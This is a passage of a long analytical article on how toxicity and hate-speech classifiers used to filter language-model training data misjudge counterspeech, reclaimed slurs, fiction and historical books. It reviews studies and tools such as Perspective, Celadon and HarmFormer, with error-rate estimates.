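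Quotation marks are the clearest sign that a writer is mentioning something, but GPT-4 flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained them and only 9.8% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is more severe, and that this severity affects the model more than the quotation marks do. The models also made fewer mistakes on replies with words such as "fake" and "lies" than on replies about "mRNA" and "gene therapy". A calm correction of the science was therefore more likely to be flagged than an angry one, which is unfortunate because the calm correction is probably more useful in a training corpus.

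### Prompts that teach the distinction

The researchers next tried to reduce these errors by changing the prompt. One version defined hateful text as text that uses hateful language, and added that mentioning such language to rebut it isn't hateful. Another gave five labelled examples. A third combined the definitions and examples and had the model reason step by step, first about whether the text used or mentioned the language, then about whether it was hateful.

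| Prompt for GPT-4 | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hate speech caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With the instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With both, and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

On misinformation, the combined prompt reduced GPT-4's rate of wrongly flagged replies from 10.2% to 4.2%, while the share of misinformation it caught fell only from 92.0% to 89.6%. With the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrongful flags fell by 73%, but the model also caught 27% less misinformation. It had apparently become more likely to let through anything that looked like a mention.

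This is better evidence that the distinction matters than the link between the two errors is, because the researchers changed the prompt and the error rate fell. But GPT-4 may have recognized quotation all along and lacked a rule for it. The original prompt had no instruction for texts that repeat hate in order to oppose it, and the new one did. For a developer the result is the same, and adding a sentence to the prompt is an easy fix.

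However, the rule excuses mention only in a rebuttal, and the examples in the prompt are short rebuttals much like the ones in the test. The condemning post about the stolen savings doesn't rebut anything. Its writer only reports what the cousin said and hopes he is ashamed. Court transcripts and victims' testimony often quote abuse with no comment at all. A developer could write a broader rule to cover these cases, but it would be easier to exploit, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that even their rule might let through harmful material disguised as counterspeech.

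GPT-4 is also an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence of how the best current models would handle the same texts.

### Counterspeech that is itself rude

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied counterspeech in 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. They mainly examined whether newcomers who post hate speech stay away after someone argues with them, and found that receiving counterspeech lowered the chance of posting in another thread by about two percentage points. They also measured how hostile the counterspeech was, using Perspective's toxicity scores. On average, it scored as less toxic than hate speech, but 88% more toxic than replies that were neither, and 330% more toxic than the average reply in ordinary forums.

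The team knew of Gligorić and colleagues' work and suspected that quotation might explain the high scores. They deleted block quotes from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored the text again, but the average barely changed. They concluded that mentions of hate speech were probably too rare to affect the average much.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Gligorić and colleagues selected replies that repeat harmful language and counted how many a classifier gets wrong. Hickey and colleagues averaged over all counterspeech, most of which may not repeat any harmful language. Suppose 5% of replies quote an insult, and removing the quotation lowers each of their scores from 0.8 to 0.3. The average over all replies would fall by only 0.025, which would be hard to see on a chart. But if a filter deletes replies that score above 0.5,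 removing the quotation would save all of the replies that quoted an insult.

The writers were also very different. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech in the first study, while the Reddit replies include "ok incel" and "You're a dipshit", which are rude themselves and contain no quotation to remove.

The check on Reddit has some gaps. It removed only block quotations, so paraphrases and phrases in ordinary quotation marks stayed in. The researchers also used a language model to find the counterspeech, and people who read a sample of what it found agreed with about 81% of the labels. If some of the mislabelled text was really hate speech, it would have raised the average score. But the researchers found only a few slurs among the thousand words most typical of the counterspeech, so these writers do seem to have seldom repeated slurs.

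So teaching a filter to recognize quotation would stop it from removing some counterspeech, but perhaps not much of the counterspeech on Reddit. The developer's aim determines whether removing the rest is an error. "Ok incel" is rude, so a high Perspective score is correct by Jigsaw's definition. But a developer who wants to remove hatred of women would have no reason to delete it, since it was a reply to someone who had suggested that women shouldn't vote.

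Hickey and colleagues also had GPT-4o label 5,500 comments, and trained two models on those labels to recognise counterspeech. The larger, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached a precision of 0.85 on comments that people had labelled. RoBERTa, which is small enough for developers to run on a whole corpus, reached 0.26, so about three-quarters of the comments it flagged as counterspeech were something else. Both figures are rough because the validation set had only 336 pairs of comments, about 7% of them with counterspeech. More labels might also have helped RoBERTa. But the gap is large, and it suggests that a small model trained on a large model's labels may reproduce the easy decisions but get wrong the ones that depend on who is arguing with whom.

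### Drag queens and white nationalists

Many LGBTQ people tease each other with words that would be insults from a stranger. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and some see it as practice for coping with real hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. It rated a significant number of the queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

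The comparison doesn't prove that Perspective was malfunctioning, because the service scores rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue for expelling a minority without one rude word. The ranking might fairly measure how much each group swears and still be useless for ranking harm. The researchers found better evidence of error by reading the tweets themselves. Some used conventionally offensive words with quite different meanings, which Perspective had failed to recognise. Even if Perspective scored rudeness correctly, a developer who filtered by these scores with a single threshold would tend to delete more of the drag queens' writing than of the white nationalists'.

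### The same post with two different authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested how much the author's identity matters by keeping the words the same and changing only the author. They used tweets from people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and looked for ones that used a slur, possibly harmlessly, and that the open toxicity classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight slurs in turn, from "queer" and "dyke" to harsher words for transgender people.

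Six gender-queer annotators judged the results, two for each post. They rated each post twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, then assuming that the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when the author was a member and 82.4% when the author wasn't. So for roughly two-thirds of the posts, the right label depends on who wrote them. A classifier that receives only the text has to give such a post the same label in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

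The instructions partly explain the size of the gap. Nine of the eleven criteria in the written definition of harm, including using a slur "in a pejorative way", applied only to outsiders, so an annotator who followed the definition closely would have been lenient towards members of the group. The annotators still found some members' posts harmful, mostly those that applied the slur to other people. They were also more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled an incident, discussed the word or objected to it. Mention therefore makes a slur more acceptable from any author, whereas only members of the group can reclaim it.

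### Telling the model who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, with three prompts. The first had only the definition of harm and the post. The second added a sentence stating whether a member of the group had written the post. The third also included four worked examples with reasons. One reason was that it isn't harmful for a trans person to describe being called a slur.

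On posts by members, the highest F1 score was 0.36 with the first prompt, 0.39 with the second and 0.53 with the third. On posts by outsiders, GPT-3.5's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when it was given the author's status. Apparently, the models became stricter with outsiders more readily than they became lenient with members.

The models did worst on 464 posts where the annotators agreed that the text itself shows the author's membership, for example by saying "some of us". No model's F1 score exceeded 0.24 with any prompt. Dorn and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't use such clues. But F1 is a poor measure here, because the recall figures suggest that only 15 of the posts were harmful, and with so few, even a modest number of wrongful flags makes precision very low. The published precision and recall allow estimates of two more informative numbers.

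| Model and prompt | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) | Harmful posts caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, post only | 60% | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, author's status | 35% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, status and examples | 20% | 11 |
| Llama 2, post only | 45% | 13 |
| Llama 2, author's status | 45% | 13 |
| Llama 2, status and examples | 15% | 11 |
| Mistral, post only | 30% | 11 |
| Mistral, author's status | 10% | 6 |
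| Mistral, status and examples | 5% | 5 |

The information about the author helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a lot when it came with examples. Both wrongly flagged about a third as many posts as before and still caught most of the harmful ones. Mistral's gains are less impressive because it flagged almost nothing. Llama 2 did not improve when the prompt only stated the information, without examples of how to use it. The posts already contained this information, so GPT-3.5's improvement suggests that the model had been overlooking it.

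Each addition of context to the prompt also made the models' scores depend less on which of the eight slurs a post contained. When the prompt contained only the post, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings.

A toxicity classifier had already misjudged all of these posts, or at least scored them very high, so the error rates would be lower on an ordinary sample. The models are also old, and Llama 2 and Mistral are small. A current model would probably make better use of the author's identity, but someone would still have to supply that information.

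### What a web page reveals about its author

Dorn and colleagues could supply the author's identity because they made it up for each test. Even in their source tweets, the evidence of identity was in the profile, not the tweet. A web corpus loses most of this evidence. Text extraction and cleaning often drop bylines, profile boxes and forum signatures, and many pages never had any. A comment thread can have dozens of authors, most of them using invented names. A few posts contain a phrase like "some of us" that suggests the author belongs to the group, but a person writing for friends who already know them has no reason to include one.

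A developer might try to fill the gap with another classifier that guesses each author's race, sexual orientation or gender identity from the writing. The guesses would have to be quite specific, because members of a group don't all reclaim the same slurs. Among the four of Dorn and colleagues' annotators who described themselves, all identified with "queer" but only two with "dyke". The classifier would also make mistakes. Even the tweet-based dialect model, which has the easier task of recognising a variety of English, labelled lists of rappers' names as African American English. A classifier that relies on style would misidentify people whose writing doesn't match the style it associates with their group, and hostile writers could learn to imitate that style.

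Accurate guesses could do more damage than wrong ones. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can cause harm, especially to people who conceal it for their safety. A program run over billions of pages would in effect produce a list of probable gay and transgender writers, including some who had told nobody. Anyone who obtained the list could look them up by web address, and the people on it wouldn't know about it and couldn't correct it. That is a large risk to impose on them in order to keep their posts in a training corpus, which many of them may not want anyway.

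A less intrusive option is to estimate what share of a site's writers belong to the group, without guessing about any one person. Suppose the annotators' rates of 15.5% and 82.4% held for the site's posts that contain these slurs.

| Share of authors who belong to the group | Chance that a post with the slur is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 22% |

A developer could reasonably keep posts containing slurs from a transgender support forum and be more suspicious of the same words on a general message board. The web address is often enough to tell the two sites apart, and corpus builders usually have it but seldom give it to the classifiers. It would give only a crude estimate of how a slur is being used, and the filter would be more likely to keep abuse that trolls post on the support forum. It would also not help a gay man who uses a reclaimed slur on a motorcycle board,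 because the filter would treat his posts like everyone else's.

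## Fiction and historical books

A filter would need the writer's identity to classify a reclaimed slur. A novel's author is usually named, but that helps very little, because the words may belong to a character the author despises. The sentence "I'll burn this house down with you in it" could come from a thriller or from a letter to an ex-wife, and only the surrounding text shows whether anyone is in danger.

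The narrator may not express disapproval either. In the invented scene where Danny empties his grandmother's account, the narrator never calls it theft. Readers expect Danny to be held to account eventually, perhaps two hundred pages later, when his sister finds the bank statements. Some works contain no judgment at all. In Robert Browning's poem "My Last Duchess" (1842), a duke courteously implies to a visitor that he had his wife killed, and nobody in the poem condemns him.

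Filters also tend to process books in small pieces. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured the toxicity of training data on random spans of up to 100 tokens, although the books in the corpus averaged 120,000 tokens. DeepMind did this only to describe its data, but many filters process little more text than that at a time. A span that short can contain a threat without the name of the character who makes it.

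Even clear signs of storytelling may not lower a toxicity score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a passage in which a man laughs and swears about a live-streamed murder. The open classifier Detoxify scored it 0.9956 out of 1. A language model wrote the passage, and Detoxify treats profanity as toxic whatever the context, so this is not evidence about published novels, though plenty of dialogue in crime fiction is similar.

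### How books score

No published study appears to have directly measured how much fiction a corpus filter removes. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared toxicity scores for different sources of training text.

Longpre and colleagues scored the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus assembled from 22 sources, for toxicity and quality. The Perspective classifier rated its books the most toxic part, with substantially more profanity and sexual content than the rest, but a separate classifier rated them above average for quality. The researchers attribute this to books containing well-edited sentences along with strong language and erotic subjects. A developer who filters for both quality and toxicity may therefore delete books that the quality filter alone would have kept.

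The team also trained a model on the Pile without its books, which make up about 7% of the data. The model's toxic output fell by about 6%, but its answers to questions got 2.7% worse. Only removing Common Crawl, which is about four times as large, hurt the answers more. The Pile's books include non-fiction, so the worse answers can't be attributed to the loss of novels alone.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) report percentages in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split a corpus of 15 datasets into 2,000-token samples and scored each one with Perspective.

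| Source | Samples scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|
| BookCorpus2 (mostly fiction by little-known authors) | 18% |
| Stories (story-like web pages) | 11% |
| Whole corpus | 4.14% |
| Wikipedia | under 1% |
| NIH ExPorter (summaries of medical research grants) | 0.1% |

One filter tested removed every sample scoring above 0.5. It would remove about 18% of BookCorpus2, more than four times the rate for the corpus as a whole. A typical novel of 120,000 tokens would lose about 11 of its 60 samples, so a model might learn from a murderer's trial without seeing the scene of the murder.

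Nobody read the samples to see which ones deserved removal, so the 18% isn't an error rate. Some may be erotica that a developer would want to remove. The scores may also reflect only the opening of each sample, if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied in 2023.

### A modern classifier on old books and newspapers

Old books cause further trouble because their language differs from that of the web comments most toxicity classifiers are trained on. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, encountered this problem while preparing Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection of public-domain text, mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. Software had converted scanned pages into text, often with mistakes.

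Arnett and colleagues ran existing toxicity classifiers on the collection and read some of the texts with extremely high scores. One text, which scored 0.99, described a drunken man cutting his mother's throat. They call its style literary, though it reads more like a newspaper's crime report. It is a depiction in either case, and they didn't want to lose or edit such texts just for describing violence.

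Other high scores are harder to understand. One text combined advice on managing railway workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the census. The researchers attribute its score to the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army", which the notice used to describe the number of census takers. A French text recording inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. It was mostly in capital letters and full of scanning errors, and the classifier tended to give higher scores to text with many capitals, which people often use online to indicate shouting.

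The classifier gave a score of 0.99 to a passage from Deuteronomy about forbidden food and tithes. Arnett and colleagues saw nothing violent or offensive in the passage and suspect that its archaic English caused the score. But the passage ends with an instruction to fear God, and they list "fear" among the words that raise the classifier's scores too much, so vocabulary could explain this score too.

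A blocklist would make similar mistakes. In one set of historical newspapers, researchers often found the word "bitch", and it always meant a female dog or other animal.

These examples show what kinds of mistakes a classifier can make on old text, but not how often it makes them. The team picked them from the top of the scale and doesn't report what share of acceptable passages scored that high.

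### Labelling old text for Celadon

Arnett and colleagues then built their own classifier, Celadon. To get labels for it, they had a language model, Llama 3.1, rate two million text samples in nine languages. It scored each sample from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability), plus violence and abuse.

| Score | Meaning, in short |
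|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies prejudice or hints at violent acts |
| 2 | Clearly expresses prejudice, but without much aggression or any attempt to spread it |
| 3 | Openly promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues persuasively for a stereotype |

This is much closer to the distinction between depiction and endorsement than Perspective's definition of toxicity is. A neutral history of a massacre should score 0, and a call for another one should score 3. But the team's definition of violence also includes "overly graphic descriptions", which are depictions. In practice, Llama reacted to almost any description of a violent event, and violence had the highest rate of scores above 0.

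The researchers compared Llama's ratings with their own on only 10 to 15 texts. Their notes show how hard it is even for people to judge a story from a fragment. In one scene from an adventure story, a man shouts a racist insult at someone called Jala. The narrator, creeping through the same house with a revolver, then threatens a Black man in the hall. The annotators' note attributes the insult and the narrator's own demeaning description to one person, although two people seem to be speaking. The digitised text has lost the closing quotation mark after the insult, which makes the change of speaker easy to miss.

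The annotators gave the scene a violence score of only 1, partly because the narrator "seems like a character the reader should not empathize with". That is a guess about the rest of the story. The narrator is alone against several pursuers and feels sorry for the man he threatens, so he could just as well be the hero.

A text can also condemn one act by endorsing another. One newspaper reports that a man hit his bride to show her who was in charge, then says he should be tarred and feathered. The annotators gave the text a 2 for violence because it approves of vigilante punishment, but a single score can't show that the newspaper was against the beating.

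### Celadon's accuracy

Llama took almost three and a half hours to label 100,000 samples, which is too slow for a whole corpus. Celadon, a much smaller neural classifier, labels the same number in five minutes. Arnett and colleagues trained it on about 640,000 of Llama's labels and tested it on another 133,000.

| Dimension | Training samples scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
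| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence and abuse | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

The researchers point out that ordinary accuracy is misleading here. If the test samples resemble the training samples, a program that always gave a score of 0 for disability would be right 97.9% of the time, and Celadon barely improves on that. Celadon gets between 70% and 75% on weighted accuracy, which accounts for how rare the higher scores are. Its wrong scores are more often too low than too high, which suits a team that wanted to keep as much text as possible.

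Both measures show only how well Celadon predicts Llama's ratings. If Llama and Celadon both give a battle scene a 2, the test counts Celadon's rating as correct, even if a historian would have given it a 0. Nobody has reported how well Celadon agrees with people on a large sample, and the paper doesn't directly compare it with the older classifiers.

### Warnings and rewriting

Arnett and colleagues decided against deleting flagged text because digitised public-domain text is scarce compared with web text, and much of its value lies in its record of how people used to write and think. Instead, they add up a text's five scores to decide how to treat it. A text with a total of up to 3 stays as it is, unless it scores 3 on a single dimension. In that case it gets a content warning, as does any text with a total of 4 to 6. A language model rewrites texts with a total of 7 or more, which made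 up only about 1% of the data, according to the team's blog post, *Detoxifying the Commons*.

Each dimension contributes at most 3 points, so a text needs points on at least three dimensions to reach 7. This protects a lot of fiction. A murder scene with no prejudice in it, however bloody, can get a content warning but never a rewrite. The rule also protects some propaganda. A pamphlet calling for violence against one race could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, for a total of 6, and would stay in the corpus unchanged, with a warning.

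Llama 3.1 writes the warnings in the language of the original text and explains why the content may be harmful. It doesn't receive Celadon's scores, and the prompt encourages it to say so if it finds nothing toxic. This is sensible for fiction, because a warning can open with the judgment that a novel postpones or leaves out. However, Llama writes the warning from the same fragment that Celadon scored, so it may misjudge the narrator, as the annotators may have. The team also left it to later work to determine whether any of this makes a trained model behave better.

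### A violence detector for fan fiction

The largest collection of labelled fiction comes from Archive of Our Own, a website where fans post stories about characters from existing books, films and games. The site had almost eight million works when researchers copied it. Authors must choose at least one of six labels for each work, including "Graphic Depictions of Violence" and "No Archive Warnings Apply".

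Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warnings*, used these labels to train violence detectors that could warn readers before they start a story. They drew three samples of 20,000 works each, half with the violence label and half without. The best detector had an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the sample, and the weakest scored just under 0.8.

The simplest violence detector performed best. It only checks which words and word pairs occur in a story, not where or how often. "Blood" counts most strongly towards violence, followed by words like "dead", "kill" and "screams", while "kiss" counts most strongly against it. One of the neural models reads only the first 512 tokens, but the median violent work in the random sample had 6,773 words, so the model often stopped long before the violence began.

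Like C4's blocklist, the simple detector may have flagged works partly for their length, since the median non-violent work in the same sample had only 1,869 words.

The detector would also make many more false alarms on the real archive, where only about 13% of works are violent. In the balanced random sample, the best detector had a precision of 86% and a recall of 87%, which means it wrongly flagged about 14% of the non-violent stories. At that rate, slightly more than half of the stories it flagged in the archive would be non-violent (a precision of about 48%). Results from an earlier version of the study, by Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), are consistent with this drop in performance. F1 scores were between 0.59 and 0.69 when one work in five was violent.

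### Thirty-six warnings

Violence is one of the easier warnings to predict. In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) tried to predict 36 warnings at once, from abortion to racism. They took the categories from the guidelines of eight universities and matched them to tags that writers had added in their own words, which gave them more than a million labelled works.

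The best model reached an F1 of 0.52, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40, so it missed three in five of the warnings. Pornography raises that average because it is extremely common on the site and easy to detect, with an F1 of about 0.88. When every category counts equally, the best model's F1 falls to 0.30. The rarest warnings scored between 0 and 0.2, and many of them concern discrimination, which hate filters are meant to detect.

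Here too, length mattered: a neural model limited to 512 tokens did best on works short enough to fit and got worse as works got longer. On works of more than 16,000 tokens, a method based on word counts beat it by about 0.15. For a corpus builder filtering novels, a simple method applied to the full text is therefore more useful than a more sophisticated one applied only to the first page, at least with the models of 2023. Today's large language models can process a whole novel at once, though at a much higher cost.

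A tag on a whole story doesn't show which passage prompted it. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024), three annotators each read five-sentence passages and decided whether they needed a particular warning. The 4,135 passages came from a search for suggestive keywords. All three annotators said yes to 9% of the passages and no to 54%, and they disagreed about the rest. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.35.

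The annotators imagined a reader who had suffered from the harm in question, so some disagreement is natural. But the models also failed on passages that no annotator had found troubling. Every model misclassified a passage about a medical student who has to find a corpse to pay his tuition fees, and another in which the narrator predicts, as a bad consequence, that trade sanctions against China will lead to racism in space colonies.

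### Depicted violence and endorsed violence

A more basic problem with using the fan-fiction labels for filtering is that they don't record endorsement. An author should put "Graphic Depictions of Violence" on a story that mourns a massacre and on one that revels in it. A story that approves of beating children, but has no gore, could carry "No Archive Warnings Apply". A model trained on these tags therefore learns to find depicted violence, whether or not the story endorses it. That is fine for warning readers, who may find either kind of story distressing, but a corpus filter built the same way would delete war novels and keep the story that approves of beating children.

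Research on violence in ancient texts also overlooks whether the writer approves of it. Abdelhalim and Regneri (2025), in *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts*, trained models to find violent passages in English translations of Plutarch's biographies. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.93, against 0.71 for GPT-4o mini, which had no special training. Classifiers can therefore cope with old-fashioned language when they have suitable examples to learn from. The labels came from a database in which historians record each act's motive and consequences, but not whether Plutarch approved of it.

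One entry in the database is the scene in which Alexander the Great kills his officer Cleitus with a spear. The passage ends with the killing. Alexander's horror at what he has done comes in the next section of the biography, though the historians mention it in a remark.

Labelling endorsement in fiction would be harder than labelling violence. Wolska and colleagues open their paper with the scene in "Hansel and Gretel" where Gretel pushes the witch into the oven. The narrator calls the witch "godless" and clearly thinks she deserved it. Read literally, the tale endorses burning someone alive, yet hardly anyone would want to remove it from a corpus. The label would have to record whether a story recommends real-life violence to its readers, and people who disagree about whether five sentences need a warning would probably disagree about that too.

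Developers could avoid many of these errors by identifying fiction before they filter. Library catalogues usually record whether a book is a novel, and the web address is enough to identify stories on Archive of Our Own. Developers could then set a higher threshold for fiction or exempt it. But an exemption would also let in *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel by the American neo-Nazi William Pierce that presents racist mass murder as heroic and has inspired real attacks.

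## Classifiers built to separate discussion, promotion and instruction

Mendu and colleagues built a classifier for web pages that aims, roughly, to recognise endorsement. A filter that could do this wouldn't need an exemption for fiction. Most of the filters described so far rate a text on a single scale from acceptable to toxic. This classifier adds a "topical" label for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, so a filter using it should keep a guide to leaving an extremist group and delete the group's recruiting page.

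### Safe, topical and toxic

The scheme has five categories of harm, and a page gets one of three labels in each. "Safe" means the page has nothing to do with that harm. The table gives examples of the other two labels.

| Category | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Histories of riots, criticism of violent ideologies | Promoting racial hatred, endorsing terrorism |
| Ideological harm | Investigations of misinformation | Health disinformation, radicalising material |
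| Sexual content | Clinical advice, relationship education | Exploitative material, presenting abuse as normal |
| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity awareness, drug policy | Detailed guides to fraud, promotion of darknet markets |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticising suicide, instructions for substance abuse |

To test classifiers against human judgment, the team needed many topical and toxic pages, which are rare in a random sample of the web. They ran GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a million pages from Common Crawl with a deliberately broad prompt, and it flagged about 50,000 as connected in any way to the five harms. The team selected pages from this set to cover a wide range of topics and added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491.

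Two in-house specialists labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The annotators who judged five-sentence passages of fan fiction reached only 0.35. A whole page gives annotators much more context, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

GPT-4 Omni selected the candidate pages for the test, so any harmful page it missed was unlikely to be included. In an earlier check, the broad prompt flagged all of about 200 relevant pages, but the team had found those pages with search engines, which may favour obvious examples.

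### The prompt's results, counted in pages

The team then wrote a more careful prompt for the same model, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning about whether a page discusses harm or promotes it. With this prompt, the model found 79% of the pages that the specialists had labeled toxic, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic, for an F1 of 0.83. Perspective API, which Jigsaw designed for rude comments, had an F1 of 0.63. Of the pages it flagged, 80% were toxic, but it missed about half of the toxic pages.

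The results for single categories are less impressive. The page counts below are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Category | Toxic pages | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 26 | 17 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 29 | 21 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 0.77 |
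| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0.69 |

Adding up the rows gives a precision of 78% and a recall of 70%, both lower than the overall figures, probably because the prompt sometimes flagged a toxic page under the wrong category. Such errors matter to a developer who wants to remove only hate, but not to one who deletes every toxic page.

The category results are also imprecise because there are so few pages. Finding 26 of 43 hateful or violent pages is compatible with a true recall of about 46% to 74%. The overall score may be a little high because the team refined the prompt to improve its results on this collection of pages. The paper mentions a held-out development set but doesn't explain how it relates to the 491 pages.

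The same prompt worked much worse with other models. Gemini 2 Flash reached an F1 of 0.64 and Gemma 2 only 0.35. A version of DeepSeek's R1 found just 3% of the toxic pages, possibly because it had trouble with the answer format. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4 Omni. Developers who switch models therefore have to test the prompt again, even if the new model is more capable. The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4 Omni, so 0.83 is a poor guide to what a prompt written for one of them could achieve.

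### Pages that report hate and violence

Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results for hate and violence to "reporting pages", which describe a harmful incident or statement without justifying it. A newspaper article about a politician's attack on a minority, for example, can contain every hateful word of the original speech. Only the framing shows that the newspaper isn't promoting the attack, and in a neutral report the framing may be as slight as "he told supporters".

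This explains wrongly flagged pages better than it explains the 17 toxic pages the prompt missed. The prompt may have missed those because hateful sites often imitate news. A site can promote hatred of immigrants by accurately reporting every crime an immigrant commits and no others, and each page on its own would look like a neutral report.

It's hard to estimate from this test how many news reports a filter would delete from a real corpus. If the 10 wrongly flagged pages were all among the 59 that the specialists had labelled topical for hate and violence, the prompt wrongly flagged 17% of those 59. In FineWeb, the prompt labelled 3.5% of pages topical in this category. At the same error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 0.6% of all pages, but it flagged only 0.3% for hate and violence, including correct flags. The topical pages in the test must therefore have been harder to classify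 than average.

Even a much lower error rate would matter. If the prompt wrongly flagged 4% of FineWeb's topical pages on hate and violence, these errors would make up nearly half of the pages it flagged in that category.

### HarmFormer's scores

To filter whole corpora, the team trained a small neural model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages it had labelled using the prompt. The model has 149 million parameters, accepts up to 1,024 tokens of a page, and classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic in each category. The team tested it on about 14,000 more pages, treating the prompt's labels as correct.

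| Category | F1 of the prompt, compared with specialists | F1 of HarmFormer, compared with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's overall score of 0.85, like Celadon's accuracy figures, measures agreement with the model that supplied the labels, not with people, so it doesn't show that HarmFormer is more accurate than the prompt, which scored 0.83. The difference matters most for self-inflicted harm. On the specialists' pages, about 7 of the 17 that the prompt flagged in this category weren't toxic. HarmFormer's score of 0.88 in this category shows that it closely reproduces the prompt's labels, so it has probably learned to flag similar non-toxic pages.

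For hate and violence, HarmFormer flagged only 44% of the pages that the prompt had flagged. The prompt had found only 61% of the pages that specialists considered toxic. If their errors are unrelated, HarmFormer would catch about 27% of the specialists' toxic pages (44% of 61%), plus a few that the prompt missed.

Most of HarmFormer's false positives are reporting pages. The prompt is inconsistent about these pages, so the training data would have contained similar news reports with different labels, and a small model can't learn a clear rule from that. The false positive count also omits every report that both the prompt and HarmFormer wrongly flagged, because the test scores those as correct.

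One test compared HarmFormer with human labels on 1,680 short texts published by OpenAI, whose annotators had labelled 522 of them as undesirable. HarmFormer found 84% of those, but its precision of 64% implies that it also flagged about 21% of the acceptable texts. The original prompt found 91% of the undesirable texts and flagged about 16% of the acceptable ones. Both had a higher F1 than Perspective API and Llama Guard 3, so HarmFormer improves on those older tools for this kind of text. But most of these texts are far shorter than web pages, and few would resemble a full news report.

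Mendu and colleagues left training a language model on a corpus filtered this way to later work, so it's still unclear how much a model gains from the topical pages that the extra label is meant to keep.

### Endorsement and instruction under one label

The "topical" label corresponds fairly well to depiction, at least for news and scholarship, but the "toxic" label covers both endorsement, such as pages that romanticise suicide, and instruction, such as guides to fraud. Of the six texts about the stolen savings, the approving post and the how-to page would probably both be labelled toxic.

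The published scores don't show whether the pages the prompt misses are endorsements or instructions. The 5 missed pages on illegal activities could all be enthusiastic posts about shoplifting or all be working guides to fraud, and the recall would be 77% either way. A developer who deletes everything toxic may not need to separate the two, but others may want to treat them differently, for example by deleting the guides and keeping the endorsements with a warning, so that a model learns what endorsements look like.

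OpenAI's moderation service, which developers mainly use to check prompts and answers, divides some harms more finely. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes its original categories. Under the annotators' instructions, a text could quote a hateful statement in order to comment on it, or depict violence neutrally, but threats and support for violence counted as undesirable. This is close to the line between depiction and endorsement. However, "extremely graphic" violence was also undesirable, whatever its purpose, and the team acknowledged that a sentence like "I will kill you" might be fine in fiction.

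These distinctions helped the annotators agree, but the classifier had only eight output categories, none for acceptable quotation or neutral depiction. It had to learn the exceptions from examples, and sometimes learned the wrong rule. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same negative words to groups of people and to objects, such as a black blanket. This taught the model that neither an insult nor a group's name is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

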